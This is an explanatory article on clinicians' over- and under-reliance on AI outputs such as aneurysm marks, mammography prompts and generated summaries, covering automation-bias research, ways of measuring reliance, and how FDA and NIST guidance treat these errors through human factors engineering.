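# Over-reliance on AI in medical decisions, and how device regulation uses human factors engineering to address it

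## What over-reliance and under-reliance mean, and where device rules come in

Clinicians now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks and draft notes, and its output is sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is correct. Psychologists were already studying both errors among pilots and industrial operators in the 1990s. Much clinical AI is legally a medical device, so the errors also concern regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators ask manufacturers to practise human factors engineering, also called usability engineering, which means designing and testing a device around what its users can perceive, understand and do.

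### A false mark on a brain scan

A trainee radiologist opens an MRI scan of a patient's brain arteries. Detection software has marked one spot as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause a severe bleed. The spot is actually an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without it. In ten of the scans, the software had falsely marked at least one infundibulum, vessel loop or tiny branching artery as an aneurysm. The study design somewhat favoured accepting the software's marks, because the radiologists first saw five sample cases in which the software was right and had to look at its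 marks before the plain images.

The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, changed their minds most. Working alone, they rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings of falsely marked spots (ten spots, three readers). With the software, they gave that rating only 7 times, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI at those spots rose from 9 to 21. Three board-certified radiologists went from 18 such ratings to 14, which could be chance, and three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 both times. The next rating up was "likely not present", so some of the residents' shift was new doubt rather than belief that an aneurysm was there. The extra scans matter more, because a patient has to undergo them whether the resident believed the software or was only unsure.

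The same residents also benefited from the software, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A resident who decided to disregard the marks after seeing a few bad ones would lose that gain. Any output can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Clinician accepts the output | Clinician rejects or ignores the output |
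|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Appropriate reliance: reports an aneurysm that the software marked | Under-reliance: dismisses a mark on a real aneurysm |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance: reports a harmless vessel that the software marked, or passes over an aneurysm that it left unmarked | Appropriate reliance: dismisses the false mark, or finds the unmarked aneurysm |

Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the resident orders another scan for an infundibulum. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Kim and colleagues measured only the effect of false marks, so their figures concern commission errors. Their readers' comments are also relevant to omission errors. Many assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it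 might miss.

The table sorts answers by whether they match the output, but a clinician can reach the same answer without being influenced by it. The residents had some suspicion about 11 of the 30 falsely marked spots when they read the scans without software. Measures of reliance therefore start from the clinician's unaided judgement, so that researchers can tell reliance from coincidence.

### Where the terms come from

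The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka treated them as the two products of automation bias. This bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement.

In one of the experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave directives. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those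 with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, which contradicted instruments they knew were accurate. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84. Like the detection software Kim's residents used, the aid improved overall performance but added errors that people without it rarely made.

Because students in a laboratory have little at stake, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested working pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found both kinds of error there too. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals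 that had never appeared.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this literature, adds the related problem of complacency, in which people pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The three neuroradiologists who were not swayed in Kim's experiment are therefore weak evidence that seniority offers protection.

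Operators err in the opposite direction too. Workers in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of what the controllers could have done for them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and an engineer at the technology company Honeywell, set out four terms that cover both directions:

- **Use** is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
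- **Disuse** is the neglect or under-use of automation.
- **Abuse** is the automating of a function, by designers or managers, without due regard for what this does to human performance.

Disuse is a little broader than under-reliance as defined here, because it includes leaving a system switched off, while under-reliance concerns a particular correct output. The concept of abuse matters most for regulation. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which places part of the cause with the people who built and installed the machine.

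They also named a common cause of disuse, false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. For example, about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose software catches every aneurysm and wrongly marks only one healthy scan in ten. Among 1,000 people, it will mark 20 real cases and 98 healthy ones, so about five marks in six are false. Real products can come close to this rate. In *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs for Incidental Intracranial Aneurysms*, an algorithm produced 182 marks on 907 brain scans, and expert readers judged 123 of the marks irrelevant. A radiologist who works with such a tool reasonably learns to dismiss most of its marks, and will sooner or later dismiss a real aneurysm.

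### Two opposite errors under one heading

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since grouped the two errors under one risk. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them is "human-AI configuration", the arrangement of a person and an AI system, or the interaction between them. This risk includes automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. It also includes emotional attachment to AI systems and the habit of treating them as human, which are less relevant to radiology than to companionship apps.

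NIST explains that a medical specialist may know little about how an AI system works and may avoid it without good reason, depriving patients of its benefits. As the system becomes more reliable and more complex, the same specialist may come to defer to it too much. NIST adds that automation bias can worsen other risks, such as false content, because an error does more damage when nobody questions it.

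Over-reliance and under-reliance should be considered together because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a clinician who accepts every output makes ten errors. After a stern warning, the clinician rejects 20 of the outputs but has no help in choosing which. On average, those 20 will include two wrong outputs and 18 right ones. A study that counted only over-reliance would record an improvement. To help patients, the clinician needs to be able to tell good output from bad, and general suspicion does not provide that ability.

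NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance for generative AI in every sector. It is not meant to regulate medical devices, and it does not cover software that marks scans, although users of that software can make the same errors of over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Marks, scores and generated text

How a clinician can check an AI output depends a good deal on its form. If the AI marks a false finding on an image, the radiologist can look at that spot and see the evidence against it, but there is no such prompt to look at an aneurysm the AI left unmarked.

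A score or classification, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or a malignancy category for a whole mammogram, condenses many inputs into one number or label, so there may be no single spot to inspect. The clinician has to compare the score with an overall impression of the patient. If they disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one leaves something out.

Generated text is a newer form of AI output. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for one of its advisory committees, contrasts it with the older tasks of outlining structures, classifying and predicting risk. Models for those tasks generally give reproducible results. A generative model produces new content that resembles its training data. Its output can vary even for the same input, and slightly rewording a request can change the answer. It can also produce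 false content in a confident tone, which NIST calls confabulation. The FDA gives the example of software that summarises a patient's visit and inserts a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. NIST describes how a doctor who reads a confabulated summary could then make a wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. The model may also supply false reasoning or citations in support, so the doctor cannot rely on them to check the output.

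The table of outcomes is also harder to apply to text. One summary may contain thirty statements, 29 of them correct, and a clinician who signs it has accepted them all. It makes more sense to apply the four outcomes to each statement than to the whole document. An allergy left out of a summary is like an aneurysm left unmarked on a scan, except that the radiologist can still see the whole scan, while a doctor who reads only the summary sees nothing that could reveal the omission.

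### What makes software a medical device

In US law, a medical device is roughly an instrument, machine or similar article that is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and, unlike a drug, does not work mainly by chemical action in the body. Software can qualify, depending on its intended use, which is the general purpose that the people legally responsible for it have in mind. The FDA infers that purpose from their claims in labels and advertising, the product's design, and how they distribute it.

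The same technology can therefore count as a device in one product and not in another. A language model that handles a hospital's administrative work is probably not a device, because the law excludes software for administrative support. A product that uses the same model to analyse a particular patient's data and propose a diagnosis probably is one, and the company that sells it is responsible for it even if another company built the model. The FDA acknowledges that generative AI is difficult to fit into this scheme. In the visit summary with the invented diagnosis, a product that its maker intended only for summarising produced a diagnosis.

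The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and generally exempts those in the lowest, class I, from review before sale. For a low-to-moderate-risk device, the manufacturer can usually file a 510(k) notification, which compares the device with a similar one already on the market (the "predicate"). If there is no predicate, the manufacturer makes a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. In the European Union, independent certification bodies called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest class, and national authorities supervise the market. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain.

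### Why a predictable mistake counts as a design problem

Device regulators treat a radiologist's decision to follow a false mark as a problem for device design to address, not simply as a bad reading of the scan. According to the FDA's *Human Factors Considerations*, the intended users should be able to use a device without errors that could compromise care. A use error is a user's action or failure to act that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. In its main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks manufacturers to reduce such errors by improving the design.

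The reasoning is clearest in the FDA's 2016 version of that guidance. Hazards can arise when an interface leads people to misread or misunderstand information, or when people have habits that the manufacturer foresaw and could have countered but did not. Because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device, the FDA gave more weight to how severe the harm could be. Manufacturers are not responsible for "abnormal use". Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the August 2026 revision describes this as a deliberate departure from normal use, beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. A resident who orders a scan after seeing and believing a mark would probably not meet that definition.

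Skitka's second experiment gives some support to this approach. She told some students that they must verify every directive from the aid, and showed some the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Neither measure reduced the number of wrong directives they followed. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced that number from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. The result is evidence against relying on a line in the instructions, but only limited evidence for design changes, since the "Verify" prompt was itself a feature of the display.

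Some of the pressure to accept an output comes from outside the device. Two of Kim's readers would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for fear of legal consequences, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring physicians become uneasy when they hear of such a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A manufacturer can change how a mark looks and how often one appears, but has little control over either pressure.

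## How reliance on advice is measured

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing the clinician's first answer, the AI output, the clinician's final answer and the correct answer. Most of the common measures leave out at least one of these.

Suppose software checks 1,000 scans for a disease, answering yes or no, and gets 900 right. A clinician reading the same scans alone gets 800 right. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so the clinician is right 80% of the time whether or not the software is. (In practice a difficult scan is often difficult for both, so their errors overlap more.)

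| | Clinician alone is right | Clinician alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is right** (900 scans) | 720 | 180 |
| **Software is wrong** (100 scans) | 80 | 20 |

The clinician then reads the scans with the software, accepting 855 of its 900 correct outputs and 70 of its 100 wrong ones.

### Agreement, acceptance and switching

Overall agreement is the share of final answers that match the software's output, here 925 in 1,000. It overstates reliance, because the clinician would have agreed with the software on 740 scans (720 + 20) without seeing its output. Agreement also rises when a clinician accepts more of the software's errors, so a high figure can be good or bad.

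Measuring acceptance separately for correct and wrong AI outputs addresses the second problem. This clinician accepts 95% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, found that students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points after AI feedback. It rose by 13.0 points where the AI was right and fell by 9.6 where it was wrong. Researchers often report results for only one of the two cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately, but only eight reported under-reliance separately.

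Acceptance rates still include cases where the clinician agreed with the output but was not influenced by it. On 20 of the 70 scans where the clinician accepted a wrong output, the clinician would have given the same wrong answer without it.

To exclude coincidental agreement, researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they change it. If our clinician keeps every answer that the software confirms, 185 answers change, which is a switch fraction of 18.5%. This figure counts the 135 switches that corrected an error together with the 50 that introduced one.

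For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who puts a patient's sepsis risk at 20%, sees a software estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half ignored the software and half copied it. As with switching, the weight is the same whether the advice was good or bad.

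### The two-part measure of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combined the first answer with the correctness of the advice. Their measure has two parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after receiving correct advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice.

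Our clinician corrected 135 of 180 wrong first answers, a relative AI reliance of 75%, and kept 30 of 80 right ones, a relative self-reliance of 37.5%. The software was therefore a large help in correcting errors, but it was also a serious danger because the clinician gave up most of the right answers in these cases.

Measuring relative AI reliance (taking correct advice) separately from relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) matters because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but participants who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite in an image-classification experiment with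 126 people, where explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at resisting wrong advice and worse at taking correct advice. A single score can also improve when people's judgement does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in the two comparisons, but participants became no better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

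The two-part measure excludes every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from the final answer whether the advice had any effect. This is reasonable for measuring influence, but it leaves out clinically important cases, such as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour, sees that the software has marked nothing, and stops looking. The radiologist and the software agree, so the case counts in neither part, even though a second look might have found the tumour. Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme that keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, which two of their 22 studies used.

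High self-reliance can also result from luck. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and participants working alone were right only about 55% of the time. Many of their correct first answers must have been guesses, which people can stick to without any insight into the advice.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than tracking their decisions, but it measures an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. When a clinic is running late, a doctor may follow a tool they distrust, and a doctor who generally trusts a tool may still reject a particular output.

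Self-reported and observed reliance are related, but not closely enough for one to substitute for the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Even if trust correlated more closely with reliance, a trust score would not show whether people follow the right advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people with more trust in the AI had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result, while average trust hardly changed (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, on a seven-point scale). A manufacturer using only a trust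 questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

### From reliance to team accuracy

None of these measures directly gives the number of patients who receive a right answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the connection. In a yes/no decision, the final answer is right if the clinician accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one, since rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves "no". Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of correct outputs that the clinician accepts and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the clinician accepts. The first route then contributes *p·a*, the second contributes (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), and the accuracy of the team is

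*A* = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

When there are more than two possible answers, a clinician can reject a wrong output and choose another wrong answer, so the formula gives an upper limit.

For our clinician, *p* = 0.90, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.70. The team gets 855 + 30 = 885 scans right. That is more than the clinician alone (800) but fewer than the software alone (900), because the clinician rejects 45 correct outputs and catches only 30 wrong ones.

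Now suppose the hospital adds a warning that the software makes mistakes. The warning cuts *b* to 0.35, but it also makes the clinician warier of correct outputs, so *a* falls to 0.90. The team gets 810 + 65 = 875 right.

| Measure | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Acceptance of correct output (*a*) | 95% | 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong output (*b*) | 70% | 35% |
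| Switch fraction | 18.5% | 10.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 37.5% | 81% |
| Team accuracy | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The warning halves the number of accepted errors, but accuracy falls because clinicians also reject more correct outputs, which outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Each percentage-point drop in the acceptance rate for correct outputs (*a*) adds nine misread scans, while the same drop in the rate for wrong outputs (*b*) prevents only one.

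Accuracy alone can mislead. A clinician with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.25 would also get 885 scans right, but would reject far more of both the correct and the wrong outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy and reliance together. They also show that when software is right 90% of the time, a clinician who follows fewer than 80% of its outputs cannot be more accurate than the software. Only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, so anyone who rejects more than 200 must reject more correct outputs than wrong ones.

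The warned clinician is better at telling correct output from wrong output, as the gap between *a* and *b* has widened from 25 points to 55. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from relying in the wrong cases. Someone who always knew whether to follow the software or their own first answer would get 980 scans right, missing only the 20 on which both were wrong. Before the warning, the clinician gets 95 fewer right. The clinician sides with the software in 185 of their 260 disagreements, close to the ideal 180, so only 5 of the lost scans come from the amount of reliance, and 90 come from siding with it on the wrong scans. After the warning, the clinician gets 105 fewer right than the ideal, 75 from relying too little and 30 from poor discrimination.

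Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. They found that participants relied on the AI too much, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis exaggerated the harm from this second problem, because it measured participants against a best possible performance that would take more foresight than anyone has. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

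Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by outcome. A clinician who follows a usually reliable tool on a scan with no sign of trouble may have made a sensible decision, even if the tool turns out to be wrong. Judging by outcome is still the right way to count harm to patients, but it is a poor way to tell whether the clinician was careless.

### When errors do unequal harm

The warning reduces accepted errors from 70 to 35 but raises rejections of correct output from 45 to 90. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the warning makes the overall result slightly worse. It is worth having if an accepted error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a rejected correct output (45 ÷ 35).

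Which error is worse depends on what the output was. Suppose the wrong outputs all miss tumours, while the correct outputs that the clinician rejects are all-clears, so each rejection leads only to an unnecessary scan. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the warning reduces total harm from 745 units (70 × 10 + 45) to 440. But in a clinic where tumours are common, the wrong outputs might all be false marks and the rejected correct ones all marks on real tumours. The same warning would then raise total harm from 520 units to 935. Reliance figures must therefore be split further, into missed disease and false alarms, to show whether a change helped patients.

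The harm a study measures also depends on which decision the researchers score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, when residents put a case in the correct diagnostic category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of those cases. If the researchers had scored only the category, they would have counted these cases as successful resistance.

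### Judgement before the advice or alongside it

In a sequential design, people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. In a concurrent design, they see the advice from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design, because switching and the two-part measure both require a first answer.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce over-reliance, since people have already thought the case through, and may also anchor them to their first answer. This could partly explain the low relative AI reliance in their study. Many clinicians will never record an independent answer before they see the software's output, so a sequential study may understate how readily they accept its errors.

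In their aneurysm study, Kim and colleagues kept the aided and unaided readings weeks apart so that the unaided reading could serve as a baseline without priming the aided one. But radiologists may read the same images differently from one month to the next, so some changes that look like responses to the AI's advice will be ordinary inconsistency. Such designs are best for measuring an average shift across many readings.

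### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers usually plant errors in the AI results, because real errors can be too rare to study easily. If a tool is wrong on 2% of cases, a reader has to work through about 600 cases to see 12 errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, and made the sham AI results wrong for 12 of the X-rays.

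Planting errors in the advice also makes the comparison between right and wrong advice fairer. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* that the images real software gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. If they are also harder for people, a researcher cannot tell whether the wrong advice or the difficult image caused the mistake. However, planting errors makes the test less realistic, because an error planted on an easy scan may be more obvious than any the real product would make.

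Planted errors are also useful for studying reliance on generated text, which rarely contains a single answer to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a user may go back to the model several times, so there is no single moment to measure switching. They suggest measuring how much of a draft users keep after editing, and whether they check its sources. But a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they barely read it. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by inserting a known error, such as a wrong dose, and seeing whether the doctor removes it.

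The proportion of planted errors in these experiments is often very high. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the suggestions in one mammography experiment were wrong on 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. Schemmer and colleagues used software that was 86% accurate, but selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong.

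This distorts results in two ways, and the first is arithmetical. If the software is right only half the time, and *a* and *b* stay as they were in the worked example, the warning raises team accuracy from 62.5% to 77.5%. The warning helps when the software's accuracy is below 87.5% and hurts when it is above that, so a trial with many planted errors could make a measure look beneficial when it actually makes care worse.

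The second is that *a* and *b* may change. Matzen and colleagues had online participants look for a letter T among similar shapes, using mock software whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. Participants were less likely to notice the software's errors when it was very accurate. Readers who see frequent errors in an experiment may become suspicious, so the experiment could understate how often they would accept a rare error in the clinic. The evidence is mixed. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a more reliable aid made people worse at rejecting wrong advice only when the display was highly transparent.

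An experiment with many planted errors can thus overstate how many errors clinicians accept per 1,000 patients while understating the chance that they accept any given error. At a 30% error rate, clinicians who accept 70% of wrong advice (*b* = 0.70) accept 210 errors per 1,000 patients. At a 2% error rate, they accept only 18, even if *b* is 0.90. Sánchez reads the mammography experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat its figures as an estimate of the effect in routine screening.

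### Vignettes and live care

Vignettes, or written patient cases, let researchers plant errors in the advice without endangering anyone, and the right answer is known in advance. But they lack the consequences, interruptions and time pressure of clinical work. Many reliance experiments are even less like clinical work because they use lay people or online workers, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

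Small sets of cases also make it easier to score well by chance, so a good score on a handful of vignettes is weak evidence of good judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven cases out of ten, a person who follows seven of its outputs chosen at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

The comparison group also affects what a trial can show. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trial registered by Akhtar and colleagues, doctors work through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group receives advice with errors planted in three of the six vignettes, and the other receives advice with no planted errors. Neither group works without AI, so a difference between them could come from bad advice misleading the first group, good advice helping the second, or both. The trial can show that the quality of the advice matters, but not how the misled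 doctors would have done on their own.

Trials in live care can answer that kind of question for patients as a whole. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez contrasts with the reader experiments, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software made its own errors at their natural rate, and the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Such a trial measures the net effect of all the accepted and rejected output. It cannot easily measure *a* and *b*, because for most women nobody independently establishes whether the software was right. A good average result can also include a group of patients whose cancers the radiologist missed with the software but would have found without it.

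## Why clinicians accept wrong marks, scores and classifications

A clinician who accepts a wrong output may have checked it and believed it, or may not have checked it. Skipping the check can be a sensible use of time when the machine is usually right.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the harm avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

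(1 − *p*) · *d* · *L* > *c*

As software makes fewer errors, clinicians gain less from checking its output. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that software marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 90% of the healthy scans unmarked. About 8,950 scans then have no mark, and six of them, or roughly one in 1,500, contain a cancer. If fully searching an unmarked scan takes an extra 30 seconds and finds half of these cancers, radiologists will spend about 25 hours for each cancer they find. If the software marks 98% of cancers instead, they will spend about 124 hours for each one.

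A health service might consider 25 hours of searching worthwhile. The radiologist has less incentive to search, because each search takes half a minute and almost always finds nothing, while any harm from skipping one falls on a patient whose cancer may not be found for years.

More accurate software can lead clinicians to accept more errors. Suppose each accepted error does 1,000 units of harm, and a check catches 80% of errors but takes effort equivalent to 4 units of harm. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents 8 units of harm on average, so the clinician checks everything and accepts only two of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 0.4%, a check prevents only 3.2 units of harm, so the clinician stops checking and accepts all four errors. The combined total of harm and checking effort falls from 6,000 units to 4,000, but twice as many patients suffer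 an error.

If five aneurysm marks in six are false, checking each mark is clearly worthwhile, but checking an unmarked scan is less so because the scan is nearly always healthy. A clinician who followed the formula would therefore inspect the marks and skim the unmarked scans, making more omission errors than commission errors. A score or category for a whole image is harder to check than a mark, so *d* is low and checking again seems less worthwhile.

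All this assumes that clinicians know *p*. In practice, they have to estimate it from past cases, and their estimates can be badly out of date.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening gave early evidence of this. Computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of today's AI, printed prompts on a paper copy of each mammogram. In a British trial, the prompts made no significant difference to readers' average performance. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, then studied the effect of incorrect prompts. They gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, 30 of which were cancers. The software had failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. The readers missed so many cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software.

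| Correct decisions | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The readers' experience in the trial probably misled them about *p*. The software missed about 30% of the cancers in the trial but two-thirds of those in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the proportion missed was unchanged.

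The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the group with software did nine percentage points worse even on correctly marked cancers. That gap could be chance, but this group also recalled fewer healthy women, so its members may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If so, the missing marks could account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers detected 33% of unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

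Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways a missing prompt could cause an omission error. A reader might search an unmarked scan less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or the reader might notice something ambiguous but take the missing prompt as reassurance that it was harmless. They added that relying on missing prompts could be rational, because this software placed about two prompts on every case, most of them distracting.

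*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking to study the same problem with current AI. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with commercial software. The set included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it falsely marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Their eyes also settled on the image slightly less often with the software, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

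That 6% fall in the fixation rate is small compared with the loss of almost half the detections. The rate is averaged over a whole case, so it doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer, and the data fit both of Alberdi's explanations. They confirm that attention changed, but not that the change caused the misses.

The results for false marks are harder to explain as deference. Readers who obeyed the software would have recalled more healthy women, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software. The software put three marks on the case, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked anything. These readers may have taken the low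 scores as reassurance, much as a CAD reader might take a missing prompt.

The readers always did the unaided round first, so a general drift towards fewer recalls could also have contributed to both results. However, the researchers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that visual search changed only in cases where the software was wrong, which is evidence against a drift in how the readers searched.

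AI can still be beneficial overall despite such losses. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that another study, published a week after Taib's, found that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. If software misses 10 cancers in 100 and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 points, readers miss about three more cancers. A gain of only four points on the other 90 would offset that loss.

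### Attention moved to where the software points

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treated attention as central to both omission and commission errors. Competing tasks encourage complacency, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite evidence of automation bias in people with only one task. This suggests that how hard the output is to check also matters.

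Detection software also helps by shifting radiologists' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking experiment, radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same shift would be harmful if the cancer were elsewhere in the breast.

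An AI label can affect how a radiologist reads a scan before the radiologist has opened it. In the German screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI labelled some examinations "normal" in the worklist, and the viewer had a tab that showed only these for faster reading. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in this tab, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because readers could compare their annotations more easily if they all used the same viewer. This behaviour doesn't show that anyone missed a cancer because of the label.

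A mark may also lead a radiologist to stop searching too early. After finding an abnormality at the marked spot, or dismissing the mark as false, the radiologist may feel that the job is done and overlook a cancer elsewhere. Alberdi's results are weak evidence of this. For cancers where the software marked the wrong place, 53% of decisions were correct with the software and 66% without it, but that gap is only four points wider than the gap for correctly marked cancers.

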